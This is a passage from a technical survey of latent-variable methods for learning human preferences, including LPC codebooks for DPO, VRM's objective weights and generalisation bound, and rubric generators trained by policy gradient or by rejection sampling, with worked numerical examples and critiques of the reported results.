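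$$-\log \sigma\!\left(b \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - b \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

A response's score is now how much training has raised its probability. Suppose training makes each of the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the preferred response 2.5% more probable and doesn't change the probability of the other response. The preferred response as a whole becomes about 140 times more probable. With $b = 0.1$, the value that Gong and colleagues use, the score difference is 0.49 and the modelled probability that this response is preferred is 62%.

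LPC adds a codebook, a list of $K$ learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, each meant to stand for one factor behind preferences. Its prior network (which sees only the prompt) and its posterior network (which also sees the preference) each output a probability for every code. The model then mixes the code vectors into a single vector,

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, e_k,$$

and adds it to the policy's internal state just before each choice of token. The coefficients $c_k$ are positive and sum to 1. In the DPO loss, $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ takes the place of $\pi(y \mid x)$, while the reference model ignores $z$.

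Picking a code is a discrete choice, so "mean plus scale times noise" does not apply, but the randomness can still come from noise that does not depend on the code probabilities. Adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each code's log-probability and taking the largest total picks each code with exactly its assigned probability. Taking the largest has no useful gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the same code with the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax method therefore replaces this step with a softmax, which divides the totals by a temperature, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1.

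If two codes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and noise of 0.1 and 0.9, adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.41 and −0.02, so a strict choice picks the second code. The softmax gives weights of 0.40 and 0.60 at a temperature of 1, and 0.02 and 0.98 at 0.1. A low temperature comes close to a strict choice but makes the gradients erratic. The weights change smoothly with the probabilities at any temperature, so gradients from the DPO loss reach both the networks and the code vectors.

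LPC's derivation motivates its training procedure but does not fully determine it. During training, LPC shifts gradually from the posterior network to the prior network by blending the coefficients sampled from each. Halfway through, the blend follows neither the posterior nor the prior distribution. By the end, only the prior's sample remains, and the average log-probability is still a lower bound on the log marginal, though a looser one than the posterior would give. Gong and colleagues chose a KL coefficient of 0.05 after trying 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

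LPC can also be combined with SimPO and IPO, two relatives of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and trains the model to score the preferred response above the other by a set margin. Its loss is the negative logarithm of a sigmoid, so the derivation of the bound still applies. IPO uses a squared error that pushes the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target. Because a squared error is not a negative log-probability, Gong and colleagues add the divergence by analogy and acknowledge that this is less rigorous.

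### What the codes add

Gong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback with each of the three methods. For each pair, they used the response with the highest overall score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the others. They then measured what share of 1,000 unseen pairs the trained policy's implied reward ranked correctly. They also tried a version with a continuous Gaussian latent variable instead of the codes.

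| Base model | Method | No latent variable | Codes | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 71.9 | 73.4 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | IPO | 74.2 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 73.5 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama3-8B | DPO | 69.3 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama3-8B | IPO | 68.0 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama3-8B | SimPO | 69.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | IPO | 68.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
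| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Codes raised accuracy in seven of the nine cases, with changes across all nine ranging from −0.9 to +2.6 points. The results favour codes only mildly, because each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so few of the differences are meaningful on their own, and all nine cases share one test set. The continuous version beat the plain method in only four cases and never beat the codes, so adding a latent variable is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Accuracy for Llama3-8B with DPO was highest with 32 to 64 codes and lower with fewer or more.

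The average score on four benchmarks of science questions, arithmetic and truthfulness rose in all nine combinations, by between 0.2 and 3.0 points. But of the 36 individual scores, 24 rose and 12 fell. Each of the two largest average gains came mostly from one benchmark on which the plain method had done badly. For Mistral-7B with IPO, the grade-school arithmetic score rose from 30.5 to 42.6. For Llama3-8B with SimPO, the truthfulness score rose from 39.5 to 53.6.

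Gong and colleagues' noise experiment shows that LPC's prior network can learn to switch criteria when the prompt contains a clear signal. This is useful, but it is not the robustness to noisy annotation that the paper claims. They reversed a share of the training labels, added a marker to every prompt whose label they had reversed, and tested on the original labels. LPC beat plain DPO at every share, and its lead was larger than usual when half the labels were reversed, but ordinary labelling errors come with no such marker.

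In another experiment, they randomly chose one of two attributes for each prompt, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, and labelled the pair by that attribute. Nothing in the prompt indicated which one had been chosen. Accuracy on each attribute changed by only −0.1 to +1.6 points, as one would expect of a prior that depends only on the prompt.

### Weights over objectives, and features of responses

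Codes and the entries in user vectors have no names. In *VRM* (Variational Reward Modeling), Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim for latent variables that correspond to something recognisable. The model uses a list of weights $w$ over objectives such as honesty and helpfulness, and a vector $z$ of features for each response, meant to capture qualities such as coherence. One network infers $w$ from the prompt, another infers $z$ from the prompt and one response, and a third computes a reward from $w$ and $z$.

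The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. With parameters 6, 3 and 1, the average weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Parameters of 60, 30 and 10 give the same averages but a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the distribution can express both a balance of objectives and confidence in it. A Dirichlet draw has no formula as simple as the Gaussian one. Liu and colleagues use implicit reparameterisation, which fixes a sample's percentile and calculates how the value at that percentile moves when the parameters change. (A Dirichlet draw is a set of independent positive numbers divided by their total, and the method treats those numbers one at a time.)

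For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and other response $y^-$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \sigma\big(r(w,z^+) - r(w,z^-)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid x)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y^+)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y^-)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

No network here receives the label, and the priors are fixed. VRM's prior over weights is the same for every prompt, unlike LPC's prior, so the divergence term penalises the model for adapting the weights to each prompt, which is what it was designed to do.

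As written, the objective offers no net benefit for predicting preferences correctly. The reward depends only on $w$ and $z$, and both responses' features have the same prior whatever their text, so the marginal probability of the preference is exactly one half. An ELBO cannot exceed the log marginal, so this one cannot exceed $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or −0.693, for any pair. A model reaches that ceiling if it gives every response the same reward and leaves $w$ and $z$ at their priors. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so a model with tiny differences in the right direction could still rank well. The obvious repair is a prior for $z$ that depends on the prompt and the response, or a smaller weight on the divergence.

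### How latent are the weights?

This objective does not tie each weight to a named criterion, so the first weight could represent an unnamed mixture rather than honesty. Liu and colleagues therefore add a supervised loss that uses UltraFeedback's separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They standardise the preferred response's four scores, apply a softmax, and train the weights to match the results. For example, standardised scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become target weights of 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10.

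The weights are thus only partly latent. GPT-4 produced the scores, so the weights reflect one language model's ratings rather than the human judgement named in the paper's title. The target is also a questionable measure of importance, because a score measures how well a response did on an objective, not how much that objective mattered to the choice. The target also leaves out the other response's scores. If both responses about the sky are equally honest and only one is accurate, a high honesty score would still give honesty a large weight, even though accuracy decided the choice.

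When Liu and colleagues removed the supervised loss, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the model can find higher-level factors without supervision, and that the supervised loss mainly improves interpretability. An equally possible explanation is that the reward network does not need the weights. Fixing $w$ at one value for all prompts and measuring accuracy again would distinguish between the two explanations.

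The reported gains are still large. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, VRM scored 92.4% on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 76.7% to 85.4%, and the other three categories rose by 1 to 3 points. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and had GPT-4o judge the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 39.8% to 50.4% with VRM in place of the ordinary reward model. For Qwen3-8B, that rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%, although the win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 60.4% to 84.0%. The tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would replicate.

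### A generalisation bound that does not shrink

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for VRM to do better on new data. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result that limits a model's error on new examples in terms of its training error and a divergence from a prior. Let $R$ be the error rate on new pairs, $\hat{R}$ the error rate on $N$ training pairs, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. Their theorem is

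$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac{5}{2}\ln N + 8}{2N - 1}},$$

where $D$ is the sum, over all $N$ training pairs, of the three divergences in the objective.

A large sample does not by itself make the penalty small, contrary to the claim made with the theorem, because $D$ grows in proportion to the sample. If the divergence averages $k$ nats per pair, then $D = kN$, and the square root approaches $\sqrt{k/2}$ instead of zero as $N$ grows. At an average of 0.5 nats, with 64,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.500, and more data would not noticeably reduce it. A model with 8% training error would then have a guaranteed error of at most 58%, which is worse than a coin toss. At 2 nats the penalty reaches 1 and the bound is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. To reduce the penalty to 0.1, the three divergences together would have to average about 0.02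 nats, so the latent variables could carry almost no information.

The proof also has a gap. It relies on a 1999 theorem about a single distribution over models, chosen after seeing the whole sample, and the theorem includes one divergence for that choice. The proof works with the divergence for a single pair until the last line, where a sum over pairs appears without justification. Deleting the sum would not fix the result, because VRM uses a different distribution for each pair and the bound leaves out the millions of network parameters that training also fits to the data.

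Liu and colleagues claim that an ordinary reward model has a looser bound than VRM because its divergence $D$ is fixed and training cannot reduce it, but they calculate neither bound. If only latent variables count towards $D$, an ordinary reward model has none, and its divergence would be zero. So the theorem gives no reason to expect VRM to generalise better, and the case for it rests on the benchmark results.

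### Cheap to train, hard to read

Numerical latent variables take little compute to fit. One reparameterised draw gives a usable gradient for the encoder, the reward model and the latent vectors together. Gong and colleagues report almost no added computation over DPO, because both methods pass each of the two responses through the language model once. A distribution over vectors can also show where the model is unsure, which VPL uses to choose questions, but only if the distribution's variance is still meaningful after training.

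Learned vectors and codes are hard to interpret. Poddar and colleagues plotted their user vectors and found clusters that matched the simulated users, and Gong and colleagues found that prompts from the same source dataset tended to cluster. In both cases, the researchers already knew the groups and could colour the points accordingly. A user has no way to check a vector of 1,024 numbers, and an auditor would need further experiments to find out what code 17 does. VRM's weights have names only because the criteria were already named in its training data.

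Ryan and colleagues avoid the problem by describing users in words. A language model guesses why a user made each choice, and the method keeps the explanations that lead to the right prediction. It then writes a short persona from them and selects some of the user's past choices as examples. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method correctly predicted 61.6% of preferences on Chatbot Arena, compared with 54.9% for VPL. On PRISM, VPL did better, with 58.2% against 55.2%. A user can read the persona and object to it, but reparameterisation can't be used because words, unlike the mean of a distribution, can't be adjusted by small continuous amounts.

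## How are written criteria trained by policy gradient?

A rubric generator writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from its vocabulary. As with a strict choice among codes, a small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change the draw. If training raised the probability of "accurate" from 0.50 to 0.51, a draw that had produced "accurate" would still produce it, so the rubric and the judge's scores would stay the same. The margin changes only where the draw switches to another word, and there it jumps, so it has no useful slope.

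The Gumbel-softmax method that Gong and colleagues used for their codes would replace each word with a weighted blend of word vectors. The judge would then receive these blends instead of text, and the gradient would have to pass through the judge as well. Li and colleagues' judge generates text by always choosing the most probable token, which would also stop the gradient. If a company offers the judge only through an online interface, the judge's gradients are unavailable.

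### Weighting samples by their rewards

Policy gradient methods change how probable a rubric is, without asking how the rubric's text could change slightly. Let $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ be the generator's probability of writing rubric $z$, with parameters $\phi$, and let $R(z)$ be a reward for that rubric. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi}[R(z)] &= \sum_z R(z)\, \nabla_\phi\, q_\phi(z \mid x) \\
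&= \sum_z q_\phi(z \mid x)\, R(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(z \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi}\big[R(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(z \mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because the gradient of $\log q$ is the gradient of $q$ divided by $q$. The last line is an average over rubrics drawn from the generator, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples. This estimator, known as the score-function estimator or REINFORCE, uses only the reward's value, not its gradient. The other factor, the gradient of $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$, depends only on the generator. We can compute it by ordinary backpropagation, since $\log q_\phi(z \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the rubric's tokens.

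For the sky question, accuracy, tone and brevity had prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of choosing response A under them were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. In this example, each criterion is a complete rubric, and the generator has one logit for each, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The generator starts at the prior. With the log-likelihood of the choice as the reward, the average reward is −0.583. The gradient for criterion $k$'s logit is $q_k$, the generator's probability for that criterion, times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This gives +0.239 for accuracy, −0.033 for tone and −0.205 for brevity. A step of size 1 would move the probabilities to 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15. These are also the gradients of the whole ELBO, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the generator equals the prior and so contributes no gradient.

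A single draw can move a logit in the wrong direction. Each reward is the log of a probability below 1, so all three rewards are negative. Drawing accuracy therefore lowers accuracy's logit by 0.05, even though accuracy explains the choice best. The average update raises that logit only because drawing tone raises it by 0.35 and drawing brevity raises it by 0.80.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes much of this noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi$ is therefore zero. With the average reward as the baseline, all three draws raise accuracy's logit, by 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.16. The true average is unknown for a real generator, so *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to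 reason, uses the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt. That mean doesn't depend on the sample it is compared with, so the estimate stays unbiased.

### One update of the generator

Suppose the generator is given only the prompt and writes four rubrics for the sky question. The judge scores both responses under each rubric, and the margin between their scores is the reward.

| Main criterion of the rubric | Score for A (preferred) | Score for B | Margin | Advantage |
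|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.41 |
| Clarity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Tone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}.$$

Here the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The update raises the probability of every token in the accuracy rubric, lowers it for every token in the brevity rubric, and leaves the other two rubrics unchanged. All the tokens in a rubric share one advantage, so if a rubric with one useful criterion and two useless ones scores above the mean, the update reinforces all three. Only comparisons across many rubrics can separate the useful criterion from the useless ones.

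A generator often changes between writing a rubric and being trained on it. In Li and colleagues' system, the version that writes the rubrics can be up to four updates older than the one being trained. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the generator wrote it, and stops rewarding changes once that ratio has moved more than 20% in the desired direction. With their 64 prompts and eight samples per prompt, each generator update requires 512 rubrics and 1,024 scores from the judge.

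Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the margins. Margins of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02 would give the same four advantages as the table, so a prompt on which the rubrics barely differ counts as much as one on which the choice of rubric matters a lot. Differences of a few hundredths may reflect little more than the judge's sensitivity to wording. Subtracting the mean as a baseline, without dividing, would preserve the difference in scale, with a largest advantage of 0.3 for the table's margins and 0.03 for the smaller ones.

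The comparison is also purely relative, so if all four margins were negative, the rubric that misled the judge least would still get a positive advantage. If all the rewards were equal, the group would provide no learning signal, so Li and colleagues discard such groups and sample replacements.

### Log-likelihood, correct verdicts and margins

The estimator works with any reward, so the reward determines what the generator is trained to do. When the reward is the log-likelihood of the preference, the average reward is the first term of the ELBO. Li and colleagues derive this version, in which the reward is the log-sigmoid of the margin.

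Xu and colleagues instead give a rubric a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. If the judge's verdict is a random draw, with probability $p(o \mid x,z)$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$\sum_z q_\phi(z \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, z),$$

which is the marginal probability of the preference with the generator as the prior. In the example it is 0.64. Samples estimate this sum and its gradient without bias. They cannot do the same for its *logarithm*, which is why that needs a lower bound. The logarithm matters when a dataset has many pairs, because it gives a pair with a marginal probability of 0.1 nine times the weight of one at 0.9. A reward for correct verdicts has no such correction, so it puts less pressure on the generator to explain the hardest pairs.

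In practice, Xu and colleagues run the judge once per rubric and always take its most probable next token. A rubric that would lead to the right verdict in 60% of random runs therefore usually earns a reward of 1, the same as one that would do so in 95%. The average reward is closer to the share of rubrics under which the judge's most probable verdict is right than to the marginal probability.

The average margin is neither of these quantities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin is the log-odds of the preference:

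$$m = \log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m).$$

Maximising the margin reward raises the log-likelihood of the observed preference and lowers that of the opposite one. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the log-likelihood is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, at a margin of about 0.4. The average margin reward is 0.6$m$ − 0.4$m$, or 0.2$m$, which increases with $m$ up to the limit of the judge's scale. A reward for correct verdicts also favours extreme probabilities. Of the three, only the log-likelihood encourages probabilities that match the share of annotators who prefer each response.

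Log-likelihood also has a weakness, visible in the earlier example of one prompt with two opposed preference pairs. The two observed preferences had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 under the accuracy criterion, 0.2 and 0.9 under brevity, and 0.5 each under tone.

| Average reward over the two pairs | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.69 |
| Correct verdict | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
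| Margin | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

With no divergence penalty, training on log-likelihood would put all the probability on tone. The other two rewards are higher for accuracy and brevity than for tone, but always using one of those two criteria gives the same expected reward as mixing them.

Li and colleagues derive the log-likelihood reward but train on 0.7 times the margin, plus 0.3 if the rubric is in a valid format. The change probably matters less than the theory suggests, because the log-sigmoid is close to a straight line over the narrow range of margins their judge can give. For the four rubrics in the table above, log-likelihood rewards would give advantages of 1.36, 0.06, 0.06 and −1.47, almost the same as those from the margins. Rewards for a correct verdict would give advantages of 0.58 to the first three and −1.73 to the last, so the clarity and tone rubrics would gain as much as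 the accuracy rubric. Correct-verdict rewards also leave more groups with nothing to learn from, since rubrics that all succeed get the same reward. If each rubric has a 90% chance of leading to the right verdict, all eight in a group succeed 43% of the time.

The experiments do not show which reward is best. When Li and colleagues used no format reward, replacing correct-verdict rewards with margins lowered accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test from 37.9% to 37.2% and the trained policy's average benchmark score from 69.5% to 66.9%. Adding the format reward to the margin raised these to 46.0% and 69.3%. No run combined the format reward with correct-verdict rewards, and none used the log-likelihood, the reward supported by the variational argument.

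### Rewards for more than the preference

None of these three rewards stops a generator from picking the winner by a criterion that had little to do with the choice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward meant to prevent this in emotional-support conversations. Its generator writes a new rubric at each turn. The rubric always covers the same three dimensions: understanding the user's perspective, acknowledging the user's feelings, and helping the user act. The weights and detailed criteria change with the conversation.

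The main reward compares the two responses criterion by criterion. With $w_d$ for the weight of dimension $d$, $C_d$ for its criteria, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the judge's scores of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

$$\sum_{d} w_d\, \frac{1}{|C_d|} \sum_{i \in C_d} \tanh\!\Big(\frac{s_{d,i}^{+} - s_{d,i}^{-}}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.7.$$

The hyperbolic tangent limits how much a single criterion can contribute. It can also be read as a rescaled Bradley–Terry probability, because $\tanh(u) = 2\sigma(2u) - 1$. A score gap of 0.35, for example, gives 0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Suppose an annotator picks one dimension at random according to the weights, then one criterion within it, and judges by that criterion alone. The whole sum is twice this annotator's marginal preference probability, minus 1. When training the policy, however, Huang and colleagues score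 each response by the weighted sum of all the criteria, which assumes a different kind of annotator.

The additional reward depends on the rubric's weights. An automatic annotator labels the support strategies in the preferred response, such as validation or advice, and a fixed table assigns each strategy to a dimension. The dimension with the most strategies should have the largest weight, and a dimension with none should not outweigh one that has some. The reward is 1 if the rubric meets both conditions, and each violation lowers it by 0.5. Its coefficient is only 0.1, but GRPO's rescaling can magnify its effect. If six rubrics differ by 0.02 on the main reward, a violation lowers a rubric's total by 0.05, which is enough to rank it below every rubric without one.

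Huang and colleagues tested the generators on 166 new pairs. After supervised training alone, rubrics favoured the preferred response on 47.6% of pairs, tied on 24.1% and favoured the wrong response on 28.3%. After reinforcement learning with all the rewards, the figures were 59.4%, 11.5% and 29.1%. Most of the improvement came from turning ties into correct verdicts, and the share of wrong verdicts did not fall. Without the reward for matching weights, rubrics were correct on 56.4% of pairs, about five pairs fewer, which is too small a difference to show that this reward helps. The target is also doubtful, because the strategies in the preferred response may not be why annotators preferred it, and the rejected response may have used the same ones.

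*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) uses no preference pairs and instead rewards a rubric for the work it leads to. A manager model asks a simulated client about the task and writes four rubrics. GPT-5, the worker model, then attempts the task once with each rubric as guidance. The reward is the client's utility for the result, as given by a hidden rubric that human experts wrote, minus penalties for questioning the client and checking the work. As in GRPO, training compares the rewards of the four rubrics with one another. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 keeps the manager close to its supervised starting point.

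The update rule is group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that uses one length-normalised probability ratio for the entire rubric. If each token in a 200-token rubric becomes 1% more probable, the whole rubric becomes about seven times more probable, but the normalised ratio is 1.01 and stays within the 20% limit.

In the published algorithm, the cost of questioning the client does not train the manager to ask fewer questions. The manager finishes its questions before it writes the four rubrics, so all four have the same questioning cost, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Masters and colleagues report that changing the weight of this cost did alter the results, so their code may differ from the published algorithm. The cost of checking the work varies between rubrics and does affect the update.

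On 44 new tasks, with the best of eight attempts chosen for each, average utility was 0.58 without a rubric, 0.68 with rubrics from the supervised manager, 0.74 with rubrics from the manager after GSPO, and 0.81 with the experts' own rubrics. GSPO's advantage over supervised training was statistically significant but uneven, with better results on 22 tasks and worse results on 19. The objective rewards good instructions rather than explanations of a past choice, so nothing in it makes the rubrics resemble a posterior over criteria. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the manager could learn criteria that correlate with high utility without causing it.

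### Estimators from chain-of-thought training

Research on reasoning has also produced methods for training latent text. One of these, JEPO by Tang and colleagues, rewards a chain of thought with the log-probability of the known correct answer given that reasoning. Li and colleagues derive the same kind of reward for rubrics. JEPO's gradient also has a term that trains the model to produce the answer from the reasoning. For rubrics, this term would train the judge, so it vanishes when the judge is frozen.

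Rewarding each sample by its own log-likelihood pushes the samples' likelihoods towards uniformity. *RLP* (2025), which uses the same bound during pretraining, proves that the bound is exact only when every thought the model might sample gives the next token the same probability. For a rubric generator, this means that either the rubric makes no difference to the verdict or all the rubrics it writes explain the preference equally well.

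JEPO's multi-sample version reduces this pressure by taking the logarithm after averaging over a group:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n \sim q_\phi}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(o \mid x, z_i)\Big].$$

In the three-criterion example, this bound is −0.583 for one sample, −0.506 for two and about −0.46 for eight, and it approaches the log marginal of −0.446 as the group grows. Each sample's reward is the log of the group's average probability minus the log of the average for the other samples, so a rubric is rewarded for what it adds to the group. If four rubrics give the observed preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.27, −0.02, −0.02 and −0.19. A group can then include rubrics for different kinds of annotator, and no single rubric has to explain every choice. Tang and colleagues found that more samples generally improved results on reasoning, although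 the gradient becomes noisier as the group grows. Rubrics would have a further drawback, because a generator that relies on variety would need several rubrics per prompt when training the policy, each with its own set of scores.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, avoid the bound by using the gradient of the log marginal, which is the average of $\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over the *posterior*, with the model as the prior. Their method, TRICE, samples approximately from this posterior by storing one piece of reasoning for each question. At each step the model writes new reasoning, which replaces the stored reasoning if it leads to the correct answer. Training then makes the stored reasoning more probable. On grade-school arithmetic and a set of harder reasoning tasks, they report better results than fine-tuning on human-written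 reasoning.

A version for rubrics would store one rubric for each preference pair. A rubric rarely makes a preference certain, so this version would need the general form of the replacement rule. That rule always accepts a new rubric if its likelihood is higher than the stored one's, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. In the sky example, accuracy would always replace brevity when proposed, while brevity would replace accuracy 22% of the time. Over many steps, the stored rubric would be accuracy 70% of the time, tone 23% and brevity 6%, matching the posterior.

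This approach would handle the two opposed pairs differently from all three rewards in the earlier table. Each pair keeps its own stored rubric, so the generator learns from the ordinary average of the two posteriors instead of their geometric mean. With continued training, the generator would come to choose accuracy half the time and brevity half the time, and would stop choosing tone. The approach would be much less effective with Li and colleagues' judge, because its bounded scores would let even the worst rubric replace the best one more than a third of the time.

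A third option is to train the model as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which produces each text with a probability proportional to a target score instead of seeking the highest-scoring text. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses this method to fine-tune a language model to sample reasoning from the posterior, and reports that the resulting variety helps when combining answers from several chains of thought. GFlowNet training has the same optimum as the exact ELBO, but it can also use text that the current model did not write, so a rubric generator could learn from rubrics written by human experts or by its own earlier versions.

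The rubric generators described here use GRPO or GSPO rather than these alternatives. *GFlowPO* (2026) comes close to the rubric case by applying GFlowNets to prompts, which, like rubrics, are instructions for another language model.

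## Can written criteria be learned without policy gradients?

Learning rubrics with policy gradients takes a lot of compute, because each update needs hundreds of new rubrics and a judge's scores under every one. In principle, a much simpler procedure also reaches the posterior. In the blue sky example, accuracy, tone and brevity had prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an annotator using each criterion would choose response A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. Suppose we draw 1,000 criteria from this prior and sample one verdict from a judge under each. We keep a criterion if the verdict matches the annotator's choice of A.

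On average, we keep 450 of the 500 draws of accuracy, 150 of the 300 draws of tone and 40 of the 200 draws of brevity. The 640 draws we keep are 70% accuracy, 23% tone and 6% brevity, which is the posterior. The share we keep, 64%, is the marginal probability of the choice. This procedure, called rejection sampling, needs no gradient, and we don't have to calculate a likelihood because the judge's random verdict determines whether we keep each draw. A generator can then learn to write the kept rubrics by ordinary supervised training, as if an expert had written them.

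### Filtering rubrics and imitating the survivors

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *OpenRubrics*. They collected preference pairs from existing datasets covering general chat, instruction-following, science and medicine. Many of the labels came from automatic sources, such as GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback and two reward models for the science and medical questions.

For each pair, GPT-4.1-Mini received the prompt, both responses and the label, and wrote a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Hard rules restate explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a length limit. Principles describe what made the preferred response better, in terms that could apply to any response. The instructions ban criteria that mention facts, names or topics from the responses, so "mentions violet light" would be invalid but "explains the cause accurately" would be allowed.

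A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, then compared the two responses under the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discarded the rubric if the verdict was wrong. If a prompt had more than two responses, the rubric had to get at least half of the comparisons right, and only the comparisons it got right stayed in the dataset. About 36,000 examples remained. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write the surviving rubric from the prompt alone, and another to judge responses under a rubric. They call the system Rubric-RM.

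*OpenRubrics* describes the filter as rejection sampling, but the rubrics that pass are not samples from the posterior, because GPT-4.1-Mini was told which response had won before it wrote them. Even if its proposals had followed the posterior perfectly, the filter would have counted the label twice. In the sky example, this would raise the share of accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83. To correct for this, one could weight each rubric that passes by its probability given the prompt alone, divided by its probability given the prompt, the responses and the label. The judge also always gave its most probable verdict, so the filter, like Xu and colleagues' reward, treats a rubric that makes the correct verdict only slightly more probable than the wrong one the same as a rubric that makes it nearly certain. None of this is a mistake in *OpenRubrics*, which uses the filter for quality control. It also makes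 sense to show GPT-4.1-Mini the pair, because rubrics written from the prompt alone might rarely explain the choice.

The filter also affects whose preferences the generator learns from, because a pair drops out of the dataset if its rubric fails. Suppose half the annotators want accuracy and half want brevity, and the judge recovers 90% of the first group's labels but only 60% of the second group's. Accuracy would then account for 60% of the surviving rubrics, and the generator would learn that it is the more common standard only because the judge is better at applying it.

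### What imitation averages

Supervised training on rubrics from many pairs moves the generator towards the arithmetic mean of their distributions, whereas the ELBO for a prompt-only generator favours the normalised geometric mean of the posteriors. In the earlier example of two opposed preference pairs, the ELBO gave the largest share, 0.37, to tone, which explained neither choice. Supervised training on exact posterior samples would give accuracy and brevity 0.34 each and tone 0.31. In the more extreme version, tone's share was 0.72 under the ELBO but would be a third under supervised training. Supervised training therefore preserves criteria that explain some choices very well and others very badly.

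If a generator writes rubrics from the prompt alone and is then trained to imitate the ones that lead to the right verdict, its first gradient step is, on average, proportional to the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The methods diverge after that, because policy-gradient training uses new rubrics from the updated generator, while imitation keeps using the same fixed set.

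Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten sets of comparisons, half of them about following instructions. The best ordinary judge of similar size reached 61.7%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics reached 57.7%. Liu and colleagues credit the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model to contrastive writing and filtering. But fine-tuning changed both the generator and the judge, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Rubric-RM scored slightly below its teachers, GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which together reached 71.3%. It passed them only when it took a majority vote over five verdicts, which raised its average to 73.0%.

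### Diagnosing the responses first

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the OpenRubrics data and argues that its rubrics are too long. Most have at least seven criteria, and randomly deleting a few before retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

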